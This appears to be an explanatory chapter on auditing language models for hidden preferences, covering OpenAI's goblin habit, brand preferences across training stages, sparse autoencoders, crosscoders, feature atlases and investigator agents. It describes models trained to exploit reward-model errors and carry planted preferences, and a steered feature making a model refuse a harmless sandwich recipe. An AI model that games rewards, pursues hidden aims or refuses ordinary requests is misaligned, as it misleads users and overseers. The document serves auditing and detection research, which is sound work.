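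A model may predict a word well in a novel without using it much in its own answers, so the researchers had the 13B versions of Llama and OLMo write freely. They tested eight predictions, each about which model would use a particular string more often. Six were correct and significant at the 5% level, but only three, for tabs, "https" and commas, would remain significant after Holm's correction for multiple tests. One feature concerned "morrow", from the old spelling "to-morrow". The string appeared in none of the 500 texts sampled from each model, but in a larger sample of 5,000, it appeared 20 times in Llama's texts and never in OLMo's.

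The choice of text seriously limits a topical audit. A collection full of fantasy novels might show which model better predicts "goblin" in a story about goblins, but it would reveal little about goblins in debugging advice.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), a safety researcher had noticed a few "goblins" and "gremlins" and asked for both words to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%.

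The word was therefore on the list only because one person happened to notice it. OpenAI has more than enough text that it could have found the word without that luck by ranking all words. The 175% rise did not seem alarming at the time, and the percentage alone can't show whether it should have, since an increase from 4 to 11 mentions per 100,000 answers is also 175%.

The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4. This time, OpenAI broke the mentions down by the personality that users had selected for ChatGPT. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Its rate of mentions per response, relative to all other responses, was

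(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) = 26.7 / 0.342 ≈ 78.

PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from*, a news report on the company's account, reports the change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 by personality. Mentions rose by 3,881% under "Nerdy", to about 40 times the earlier level, and by 737% under "Quirky". They fell under "Efficient" and "Professional".

A factor of 78 is a reason to investigate the Nerdy personality, but it doesn't establish the cause. The instruction to use playful language in Nerdy's system prompt could have encouraged mentions of goblins without any special training. People who choose a nerdy assistant may also talk more about fantasy games. An outside auditor could test both explanations by sending identical prompts with and without the personality.

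OpenAI, which could examine the training itself, used its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, tending to score the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. If the words had made no difference to the reward, the figure should have been around half. The 76.2% doesn't measure the size of the bonus, and outputs with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways.

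Even a general reward for playfulness could make "goblin" more common. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) explains that a widely used form of reinforcement learning credits all the tokens in an answer for its score. If a witty answer containing the word "goblin" scores well, training reinforces the use of that word along with the wit.

That paper traces a different verbal habit, the use of "Wait" in models' written reasoning. When the original model did not use the word this way, reinforcement learning alone did not introduce the habit. It appeared only after further training on text that included examples of reasoning. By analogy, the models probably already mentioned goblins now and then, and the Nerdy reward made them do so more often.

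### How the habit spread and what the repair did

The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, yet the model also mentioned goblins without it. OpenAI tracked these mentions during training with and without the prompt, and they rose by nearly the same relative proportion in both cases. If both rates double in ordinary use, a third of the additional mentions will occur outside the Nerdy personality, because that personality accounts for so few responses.

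OpenAI suggests that reusing the model's outputs in training helped the habit spread. Playful answers that mention goblins earn a high reward, so the model writes more of them. Some of its answers then become examples for supervised fine-tuning, which makes a later model more likely to use the word whatever its personality. The company found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as part of the same habit, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

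This evidence fits OpenAI's explanation well. The most direct test would be to train two copies of a model, one with the reward and one without, and compare their mention rates, but OpenAI's account doesn't include this test.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, which caused an immediate drop in GPT-5.4's mentions. This is consistent with the earlier figures, which imply that total mentions would have fallen by about two thirds if Nerdy users had switched to personalities with the average rate elsewhere. The company also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered training data that contained creature words.

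GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. OpenAI therefore instructed GPT-5.5 in Codex not to mention goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". This masked the habit without removing it from the weights, and OpenAI published a command that lets users delete the instruction. The account gives no mention rate for a model trained entirely after OpenAI changed its training, so it can't show how well the changes worked.

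The instruction became public when OpenAI posted part of Codex's code on GitHub. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* notes that it appeared twice in the same prompt. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes how one user then tried to bring out the habit with direct questions. Asked ten times for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 always said "giraffe", while GPT-5.2, an earlier model, said "goblin" five times. GPT-5.5 also mentioned no goblins in ten answers to an open question about fantasy and adventure.

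The user took these results as evidence that the habit did not come from reinforcement learning from human feedback, but OpenAI soon traced it to a reward. Ten answers are far too few to find a rare habit. The questions were also unsuitable, because the goblins mostly appeared as metaphors in answers about something else, and a question about creatures might not trigger them. LM Arena, a site where people compare models, could see the increase in goblin mentions in its ordinary traffic.

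Language models' overuse of "delve", "meticulous" and "intricacies" may have a similar origin. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reviews research in which the evidence pointed to learning from human feedback, and neither the models' architecture nor their training text explained the overuse.

### Brand picks at each stage of training

A preference for a brand can also come from rewarding certain answers, even if the brand hardly appears in the training data. As described earlier, language models often name a market leader but pick a more specialist brand when asked for a recommendation. To find out when this difference develops, Parikh examined saved copies from each stage of training for three series of open models (OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 3.1 32B and Tulu 3 8B).

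Parikh gave each copy a list of three brands and asked, "Which one would you pick?" The list contained the market leader, the brand that most of the 102 commercial and open models picked, and one other. He started the reply with "I'd pick" and measured the probability of each brand coming next. He presented every list in both orders because the models favoured the brand listed first before fine-tuning.

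The table gives the probability of the usual pick against the market leader, averaged over the 26 categories in which they differ:

| Models | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | Change at preference optimisation (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 58% | 52% | +24 points (16 to 33) |
| Tulu 3 8B | 54% | 58% | +11 points (6 to 16) |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 63% | 57% | +16 points (7 to 25) |

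Fine-tuning made little difference, preference optimisation moved all three models toward the usual pick, and reinforcement learning then changed little. The rise was similar, at 9 to 14 points, with lists that the fine-tuned models had written themselves.

The models already associated the specialist brands with quality before preference optimisation. After pretraining alone, Tulu completed "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20 attempts, and "A well-known web browser is" with Chrome in 10. The pretraining text apparently linked Firefox with recommendations and Chrome with being well known.

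Parikh found little evidence that the later shift came from preference data recommending the specialist brands. He searched the data for requests that mentioned one of the 26 categories together with a word such as "recommend" or "best". In 260,000 pairs of answers for OLMo 3, the better-rated answer named the usual pick first only three times, and the rejected answer did so once. Tulu's data contained similarly few examples. In OLMo's fine-tuning data, the market leaders came first 43 times and the specialist brands 8 times.

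The shift also extends beyond brands. When OLMo 3 7B chose between sauces, the probability of pesto rose from 5% after pretraining to 27% after fine-tuning and 67% after preference optimisation, while ketchup fell from 72% to 6%. The models may therefore have learned a general idea of what a good choice looks like, which favours Brooks over Nike and pesto over ketchup.

### The suspected role of judge models

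Parikh suspects that this general taste comes from the language models used to judge answers. For Tulu, GPT-4o rated answers from 22 models. For OLMo 3, language models judged half of the pairs. Each of the other pairs combined an answer from Qwen 3 32B, labeled as better, with one from a much smaller model. If a judge consistently rewards answers that seem discerning, the trained model might learn to prefer discerning choices even on subjects absent from the data.

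To test this on Tulu, Parikh looked at categories where GPT-4o recommended a different brand from the one Tulu favoured after pretraining. Preference optimisation moved Tulu's choice toward GPT-4o's brand by 8 points, with a 90% interval from 2 to 14. This is fairly weak evidence for the idea. The GPT-4o available in 2026 was a later version than the one that rated the data. GPT-4o's recommendations may also match those of most other models, in which case Tulu would have moved toward them whichever model judged its answers.

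OLMo 3 had no single judge, so Parikh tried the brands Qwen favoured instead. The two OLMo models moved by −4 and +3 points, and neither change was distinguishable from zero. This doesn't support the hypothesis, but it doesn't rule out an influence from the other judges either, because Qwen supplied only half of the better-rated answers.

The stage at which the preference appears also depends on how one measures it. The following table shows how often each model selected the usual pick from its own series' lists when it generated complete answers, with the figure from probabilities in brackets:

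| Models | After fine-tuning | After preference optimisation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 34% (37%) | 36% (51%) | 42% (50%) |
| Tulu 3 8B | 38% (42%) | 49% (51%) | 55% (51%) |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 46% (45%) | 61% (58%) | 61% (58%) |

For OLMo 3 7B, the probabilities jump at preference optimisation, but the sampled answers barely change until reinforcement learning. This may be because Parikh measured the probabilities in a reply that he began with "I'd pick", whereas a model generating freely may begin differently. Users see the sampled answers, so an auditor who measured only probabilities would place the change too early for this model. The two measures agree much better in the other two series, so preference optimisation is the most likely source overall, though all three series come from one laboratory and have similar training.

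Other habits can arise at other stages. When Parikh ran the one-word census on the same open models, fine-tuning moved them furthest toward the answers that most models give. OLMo 3.1 32B's surprisal fell from 5.88 bits to 2.44 after fine-tuning, then only to 2.18 after preference optimisation. Part of the first drop comes from the model learning to answer questions, since before fine-tuning it only continued text.

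### What a search of the training data can find

Searching training data for a word works best when the data contain the habit itself. OpenAI could search GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data for examples that mentioned goblins and filter them out. Someone still had to read the matches, because the filter would otherwise have also removed examples where frogs were mentioned for a legitimate reason.

The origin of "serendipity" is less certain. When asked to pick a word, OLMo 3.1 32B never chose it before fine-tuning, but chose it in 14% of its answers afterwards. The word occurs in 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples. In some of these, an artificial tool returns random words, and it returns "serendipity" most often, 21 times. These examples are a plausible source, but Parikh treats the link as a correlation and proposes training a model with and without them to test this.

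A search that finds almost nothing is also informative. OLMo's preference data contains few brands, so the model probably didn't copy its picks from explicit recommendations. The data could still have had an indirect effect, because a preference for specialist brands could come from thousands of comparisons about cooking, travel or prose style. A text search would also miss a reward like the one behind the goblins, since the reward is a score and need not appear in the text.

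To test whether a judge model's preferences carry over to models trained on its ratings, researchers could have two different models rate the same pairs of answers, then train two copies of one model, one on each set of ratings. If each copy's picks moved toward the brands its own judge prefers, the ratings would be the cause. Searching the training text for particular words could not reveal this, because both copies would have trained on the same text.

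## Looking for preferences in a model's internal features

The tests described so far rely on a model's answers, its output probabilities or its training data. An auditor who has the weights can also examine the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes while producing an answer. Whatever makes a model recommend brand A must affect these numbers before the name appears, so they might reveal a preference that the auditor's questions missed. But one activation can contain thousands of numbers that mean nothing to a reader, so the auditor first has to break it down into recognisable parts.

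### How a sparse autoencoder works

The usual tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It relies on the assumption that a model represents each concept as a direction in activation space, and that an activation is roughly the sum of a few such directions. A space with thousands of dimensions can hold very many nearly perpendicular directions, so a model can represent many more concepts than its activations have dimensions.

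Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from that year. The first part of their SAE, the encoder, calculates how active each feature *i* is in an activation *x*:

*f*ᵢ = ReLU(*w*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ),

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The second part, the decoder, multiplies each feature's direction *d*ᵢ by its activity and adds up the results to rebuild the activation:

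*x̂* = *c* + Σ *f*ᵢ*d*ᵢ.

Training adjusts the weights *w*, the directions *d* and the constants *b* and *c* to minimise the average of

L = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ‖*d*ᵢ‖

over a large collection of text. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises active features, so the SAE uses only a few at a time, and λ sets the balance between the two. Many newer SAEs have no such penalty and simply keep the *K* most active features. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports that this 2024 variant achieves a better trade-off between accuracy and sparsity.

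Suppose a toy model's activations have two numbers, and an SAE has learned the directions (1, 0) for running shoes, (0, 1) for brand A and (−1, 0) for tax. If the encoder's weights equal these directions and the constants are zero, the activation (3, 4) gives the three features activities of 3, 4 and 0. The decoder returns 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) = (3, 4), which matches the original activation exactly. With λ at 0.1, the loss is 0.1 × (3 + 4) = 0.7.

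However, a single feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) and an activity of 5 would also give (3, 4), with a loss of only 0.5. If brand A and running shoes nearly always appear together, training will favour one merged feature over two separate ones. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes the same problem with a "red triangle" feature that replaces separate "red" and "triangle" features. The features an auditor sees therefore depend partly on the SAE's training penalty and may not match the concepts the model uses.

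Templeton's largest sparse autoencoder (SAE) had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. Its reconstructions left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained, and a preference could be represented in that unexplained part.

### From prompts to a causal test

Researchers usually label a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active, often with a language model's help. With a labelled SAE, an audit for brand A could run as follows:

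1. Give the model questions about running shoes and a matched set of questions on other subjects. Record the activations at one layer, often near the middle of the model.
2. Encode the activations and rank the features by how much more active they are on the shoe questions.
3. Read the labels of the top features and the texts behind those labels.
4. Check the labels on new text.
5. Add or remove a promising feature while the model answers, and measure how the mention rate changes.

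Step 4 requires checking that a "brand A" feature is inactive on text unrelated to A and active on text related to A. The usual labelling method provides little evidence on the second point, because it only considers texts on which the feature was active. To test this, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write ten new texts similar to those that activated each feature. They tested 1,347 features with good labels from an SAE with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Of these, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, including 23 that were active on at most a fifth. People judged most of the texts that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from the originals, so poorly matched texts do not explain the failures.

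The researchers excluded rarely active features from their figure of six in a hundred, and a feature for a small shoe brand could well be rarely active. Wider SAEs also did worse on average. An inactive "brand A" feature is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't representing brand A.

In step 5, the auditor steers the model by adding or removing a feature. To add a feature, the auditor replaces the activation *h* with *h* + *sd*, where *d* is the feature's direction and *s* is the chosen strength. To remove it, the auditor subtracts *fd*, the feature's current contribution, from *h*. The best-known example of steering is Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge in its replies because its feature for the bridge had been strengthened.

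The most active feature for a concept is often the wrong one to steer. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish features that respond to a concept in the input from features that produce it in the output, and found that few do both. One feature in Gemma 2 responded strongly to the word "primary", but strengthening it made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from that word. Another was not especially active on words for hair, but strengthening it produced coherent sentences about hair. When the researchers kept only features that had a large effect on the next word, the number of concept words in a short continuation roughly doubled. An auditor who removed only the most active brand feature and saw no change could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't favor the brand. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026)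 likewise reports that statistical scores alone are a poor way to find effective features.

### Why an active brand feature is not a preference

An active "brand A" feature shows that the model is representing brand A, but it would also be active if the user had mentioned A or if the model were about to warn against it. In Parikh's tests, models often named one brand and picked another, so knowing a brand well is different from recommending it. Templeton and her co-authors make a similar distinction between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying.

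Strengthening a feature doesn't show that the model already had a preference. Claude had no known habit of bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge before Anthropic strengthened its feature for the bridge, and the same treatment could probably make a model talk about almost any brand. Removing a feature is more informative, but it needs a control, because even an impartial model would stop recommending a brand it could no longer represent.

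One control is to test what the model still knows. Suppose that comparable models name A in 20% of their answers, and that an auditor gets these invented results:

| | Unchanged model | Without a "brand A" feature | Without a "promoting A" feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names A when asked for running shoes | 60% | 2% | 21% |
| Answers factual questions about A correctly | 95% | 30% | 94% |

The middle column shows only that the model needs the feature to talk about A. The last column is much better evidence of a preference, because removing that feature returns the mention rate to the baseline and leaves the model's knowledge intact. The auditor should also remove a few random directions of similar size, since any large change to the activations can disrupt an answer. Even then, the label "promoting A" could be wrong. If the feature represents good cushioning for beginners, the model may have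 a good reason to prefer A.

### Subtracting one model's activations from another's

An SAE describes everything a model represents, most of which has nothing to do with the preference. Model diffing narrows the search by comparing two models to find what training changed. The simplest method is to run the same text through an old and a new version and subtract:

δ = *h*_new − *h*_old.

Averaged over many unrelated texts, δ shows what the new version represents more strongly whatever it is reading.

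Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They used 33 narrowly fine-tuned models: 20 had learned false facts, 6 gave harmful advice, 6 played a game in which they hid a secret word, and one preferred cats. For each model, the researchers averaged δ at each of the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary web texts. They read the result by inserting it into a prompt that makes the model repeat whatever word it receives. They also added it to the model's activations during unrelated requests.

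The cat model is the case most similar to a brand audit. It was fine-tuned only on number sequences, through which another model had apparently passed on a preference for cats, yet the difference in activations produced the words "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers added this difference while the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about cat coffee.

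To measure how useful this was, the team gave the results to an investigator agent based on GPT-5, which could also question both versions of the model. Another language model graded the agent's conclusions from 1 to 5:

| What the agent had | Questions allowed | Found the broad aim (grade 2 or higher) | Found most details (grade 4 or higher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
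| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent identified the love of cats without asking a question. The differences also remained readable when the researchers compared some of the models with a version from before chat training. That comparison is useful if a developer hasn't released the immediate predecessor.

These rates are probably much too high for ordinary preferences. The researchers suspect the traces are a form of overfitting. Every example in a narrow dataset shares a subject, so the model can lower its training loss by representing that subject all the time. To test this, they replaced the component of the new model's activations along δ with the old model's. This worsened predictions of the fine-tuning text in all three models they tried and improved predictions of ordinary text in two of them.

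Adding unrelated text to the training data removed most of the trace. With one ordinary web text for every ten narrow ones, the trace was much weaker. With equal amounts, none of the agents averaged above grade 2. In Llama 3.2 1B, the drop was partly because the model learned the false facts less well, but the other two models still learned them fairly well. Broad chat training left little or no readable trace. The team therefore warns that narrowly trained models may be poor substitutes for real ones, and adds that mixing in other data may not remove every artefact.

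Fine-tuning a model only on praise for one shop's own shoes might leave a trace that subtraction could detect. The goblin habit and the preference for specialist brands developed during training on very varied data, so subtraction might well have missed them.

### Crosscoders

Subtraction doesn't work if two models have different architectures, because their activations don't line up. A crosscoder solves this with one set of feature activities and two sets of directions. When both models read the same text, it reconstructs their activations as

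*ĥ*_A = *c*_A + Σ *f*ⱼ*d*ⱼ_A and *ĥ*_B = *c*_B + Σ *f*ⱼ*d*ⱼ_B.

If a feature's direction for model B has a length near zero, the feature appears to be unique to model A.

A concept can look new when training only strengthened it. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, another 2025 paper by Minder, Dumas and colleagues, traces this error to the penalty on active features. In a simplified case with one feature and one text, let *t* be the concept's true contribution to a model's activation and *u* its contribution in the reconstruction. Minimising (*t* − *u*)² + λ*u* gives *u* = *t* − λ/2, or zero if *t* is below λ/2. If λ is 1, a contribution of 3 in the new model shrinks to 2.5 and one of 0.4 in the old model disappears, so the concept appears to exist only in the new model.

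The crosscoder may also represent the same concept with one feature in the new model and a different combination of features in the old one. In a comparison of Gemma 2 2B before and after chat training, one or both of these errors affected most of the 3,176 features that seemed unique to the chat version. Keeping only the most active features across a batch of texts, without a penalty, largely fixed the problem.

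Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) used this improved kind of crosscoder in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* and reserved some features for each model alone. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B and found a Qwen feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but it produced propaganda when they strengthened the feature and a more truthful answer when they suppressed it. This is good evidence that the feature influences Qwen's normal behaviour.

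The evidence for Llama's "American exceptionalism" feature is weaker. Strengthening the feature turned a balanced answer into an assertion of American superiority, but suppressing it had no interpretable effect. Llama can evidently express this view, but the experiment doesn't show that the model favours America by default.

Most of the features reserved for one model didn't correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, and Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend the method only for finding candidates to test. The results also varied across the five training runs. The Communist Party feature appeared in all five, the American one in four, and features for more specific Chinese political narratives in two or three.

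The researchers found the political differences they had expected, and also an unexpected feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals on copyright grounds. Strengthening it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Another feature made GPT-OSS identify itself as ChatGPT. An auditor could suppress such a feature to test whether a model recommends its developer's assistant because of its assigned identity.

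### Reference feature atlases

A crosscoder for two models has to be trained again for every new pair. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, instead train one dictionary on several models and reuse it. Their method separates what a new model shares with the others from what is left over:

1. Train a shared dictionary of 65,536 features, the atlas, on the activations of four reference models reading the same text. Label its features once.
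2. Run the same text through the reference models and the new model. Let *z* be the activities of the atlas features, which come from the reference models alone, and *h* the new model's activation. Fit a linear map *D* so that *Dz* is as close to *h* as possible.
3. Calculate the residual, *r* = *h* − *Dz*, which is the part of the activation that the atlas can't reconstruct.
4. Train a small SAE on *r*. Its features form the residual dictionary.

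If all the models represent desserts and recommendations in similar ways, the atlas should account for both. A brand that only the new model promotes should end up in the residual.

Wu and Che used five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained one atlas without Mistral and another without Qwen 2.5, so that each omitted model could serve as the new one. They then planted three preferences in both of these models, one at a time, each with a LoRA, a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour without full retraining. The preferences were for Lunaria Mousse, an invented dessert brand; Ptolemaic epicycles, the small circles that ancient astronomers added to planetary orbits around the Earth; and the Flying Spaghetti Monster, the deity of a parody religion.

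The altered models expressed the planted preference in every answer to prompts designed to bring it out, and in none of the answers to control prompts. For each preference, the researchers trained a residual dictionary of 4,096 features on both sets of transcripts. They ranked the features by how much more active each was on the transcripts expressing the preference than on the control transcripts, and noted the rank of the first feature that clearly concerned the planted subject.

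That feature ranked first in all six runs, which consisted of three random seeds for each of the two models. Each run's figure is an average over the three preferences. Since no rank can be better than 1, an average of exactly 1 means that the right feature came first for every preference in every run. On Mistral, the researchers also tested an ordinary SAE and a crosscoder that compared the altered Mistral with Llama:

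| Method | Data needed for each new model | Average rank of the first relevant feature | Median activity ratio of the top six features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 400 million tokens | 12 (±6) | 9.7 |
| Crosscoder with Llama | 400 million tokens | 9 (±5) | 10.7 |
| Atlas and residual dictionary | About 53,000 tokens and 360 transcripts | 1 (±0) | 8.5 |

(The activity ratio compares transcripts that express the preference with controls. The atlas itself took a further 150 million tokens, but only once.)

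Neither baseline method ranked the planted preference first, but an auditor who read the top 20 labels from either would usually have found it. Their top features also distinguished the two kinds of transcript at least as sharply as those from the residual dictionary. The atlas's clearest advantage is that it needs far less new data for each model.

Wu and Che attribute the better ranking to the atlas, which absorbs common features, such as stock assistant phrases, that could otherwise rank highly. The training data may also have helped. In one case, 59% of the tokens used to train the residual dictionary came from transcripts that expressed the preference, whereas the baselines apparently trained mostly on other text. Training an ordinary SAE on the same transcripts would show how much of the improvement comes from the atlas. Wu and Che didn't run the baselines on Qwen, so the comparison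 covers only one model family.

The larger limitation is that the auditor must already have prompts that bring out the preference and matched prompts that don't. Anyone with the resulting transcripts could have discovered Lunaria Mousse by reading a few, or by ranking words as in the search for goblins. The experiment shows that the method can locate the features behind a known preference, but it doesn't test whether it can discover an unknown one.

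### Removing the planted preferences

Wu and Che also subtracted a combination of the top six residual features while the models wrote. Averaged over the six model-preference pairs, the share of answers expressing the preference fell from 100% to 59% at a strength of 14, 5% at 15 and zero at 16. Subtracting the features only while the models read the prompt had no effect, even at a strength of 64. The preference therefore seems to depend on what the model computes as it writes.

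The control answers never mentioned the planted subjects before or after the intervention, so the lack of mentions doesn't measure whether the answers were still good. A model that gave vague advice about desserts would count as a success, and the researchers acknowledge that such interventions can make answers generic.

They had better controls when they examined Qwen's treatment of politics, where nobody had planted anything. The residual dictionary contained a group of features for emergency powers, restrictions on the media during unrest, and arguments that put public order above individual rights. Subtracting these features reduced political refusals from 100% to 64%, and the share of answers framed around law and order from 100% to 42%. The subtraction had essentially no effect on 100 prompts about mathematics, code, recipes and the weather. However, the percentages come from only 20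 political prompts, which the models answered 50 times each.

Whether a feature lands in the residual also depends on the reference models. Those in the Qwen study were all Western, and Wu and Che note that including a model with a background closer to Qwen's might have moved the political features into the atlas. Likewise, if every reference model favours Toyota, a preference for Toyota will appear in the atlas instead of the residual. The residual will also contain some ordinary features, because the atlas failed to explain 31% to 53% of the variance even in its own reference models.

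### Putting activations into words

The methods so far give an auditor a list of features with short labels. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained language models at Anthropic to describe an activation in sentences instead. Their system has two parts, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation *h* and writes an explanation *z*. The reconstructor sees only the explanation and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises the average of

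‖*h* − R(*z*)‖²,

where R(*z*) is the reconstructor's output. The explanation therefore has to contain information that helps to rebuild the activation. Before this training, both parts practise on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, because otherwise the verbaliser produces nonsense. The finished systems explained 60% to 80% of the variance.

These explanations helped Anthropic trace a habit much as OpenAI had traced the goblins. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English requests in Russian or another language. The explanations mentioned the user's supposed native language well before the model began writing in it. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, and they found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language.

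An auditor can also use the explanations for steering. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the explanation to describe a mouse, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time, the model switched to "mouse" or "house". An auditor could similarly replace brand A with brand B in an explanation and measure whether the model's recommendations shift from A to B.

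That test is important because the explanations often contain false statements. One, for a text about Korean history, named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers could check claims about the text the model had read, but they had no comparable way to check claims about what the model was thinking, such as why it preferred a brand.

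Another problem for a preference audit is that the verbaliser, as a copy of the model under study, may have the same preference. If an activation represents only "a popular running shoe", the verbaliser might still write "brand A" because of its own preference. The knowledge it inherits can also be useful, and in a rerun of a 2025 auditing game it helped agents discover a model's hidden aim. To check for an inherited preference, an auditor could try a verbaliser made from an earlier version of the model that doesn't favour brand A. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw verbalisers transfer well between related versions, although they didn't study this carefully.

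The method also takes a lot of computation. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Each explanation is about 500 tokens long, so it is impractical to explain every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### Missing features, wrong labels and unsuitable prompts

An SAE may have no single feature for the concept an auditor wants to test. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into separate features for commas, full stops and question marks, with none for punctuation in general. A brand could split into features for its shoes, its sponsorships and its share price. Removing one might lower the mention rate from 60% to only 50%, so the auditor would underestimate the effect of the whole group. In a related failure, a general "brand A"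 feature doesn't activate where a more specific one, such as a feature for A's best-selling shoe, activates instead.

Features can also change when researchers train the same SAE again from a different random start. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that the features that reappear carry most of the information relevant to a model's predictions. The others mostly respond to rare surface details, though as a group they tend to occupy the same region of activation space each time. If a brand feature appears in only one of several runs, an auditor should test the surrounding group of features before dismissing it or using it as evidence. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) points out that the true components of a real model's activations are unknown, so the auditor can't check the feature against them.

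Labels can mislead because they describe a feature at its most active. Templeton's team found that the strongest activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature were nearly all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones were also on other bridges and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that the feature usually activates on something other than the bridge. A "brand A" feature might similarly respond to sportswear in general, so an auditor should check weak and moderate activations as well as the strongest.

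The choice of prompts limits every method that ranks features by contrast. If a model promotes A only to people with sore knees, and none of the prompts mentions knees, the relevant feature may never become active. If all the shoe questions mention a budget and the control questions don't, a feature for prices could rank highest. The auditor also has to confirm the result on new prompts, as with a ranking of words.

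All these methods also require access to the model's weights, or a developer willing to run the analysis. Outsiders can apply them to open models such as Llama and Qwen, but not to the models behind ChatGPT or Gemini. Testing an open model on questions copied from ChatGPT would reveal only the open model's preferences.

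## Output-based and internal methods compared on planted preferences

An auditor of a commercial model has no known answer to check the results against. If the auditor finds no favoured brand, the model may not have one, or the auditor may have asked the wrong questions. Researchers therefore test audit methods on models in which they have planted a preference, so that they can count how often each method finds it.

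Researchers commonly plant a preference in one of three ways. They can fine-tune a model on conversations that show the preference, or on documents that describe it, such as invented news reports about the model. They can also use preference optimisation, with pairs of answers in which the higher-rated one shows the planted preference.

### Investigator agents and Petri

A person can audit a model with a planted preference only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but an investigator agent can start afresh every time. The agent is a language model that prompts the target, follows up on odd responses and then lists preferences the target may have. Besides ordinary chat, it may have tools that, for example, send a hundred prompts at once or list the target's active features. A separate language model, given the right answer, grades the list. Researchers measure how much a tool helps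 by running the agent many times with and without it.

Petri is an open-source program that automates part of this work. Given a short description of a situation, an auditor model converses with the target, playing the user and simulating anything else the situation requires. A judge model then scores the transcript for traits such as deception and flattery. Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 situations. According to *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026), the nonprofit Meridian Labs took over development in May 2026, and version 3.0 lets researchers adjust the auditor and the target separately.

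Many of Petri's ready-made situations involve opportunities for sabotage, so they are a poor starting point for a commercial audit. An auditor would have to write new ones, such as one in which a runner on a small budget asks for advice over several messages, and have the judge score favouritism toward a brand.

### The 2025 auditing game

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), had four teams of people audit the same model. To make it, the researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on about 520,000 invented documents about a fictional Oxford study. The documents described 52 errors in reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of these errors and held back the other five. Many of the errors amount to topical habits:

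- Recipes include chocolate, even where it doesn't belong.
- An answer that mentions a film ends by recommending similar films.
- Travel advice tells people to drink bottled water, even where tap water is safe.
- Answers about politics urge the user to vote.
- Advice on personal finance encourages the user to open more accounts.
- Discussions of the environment leave out climate change.

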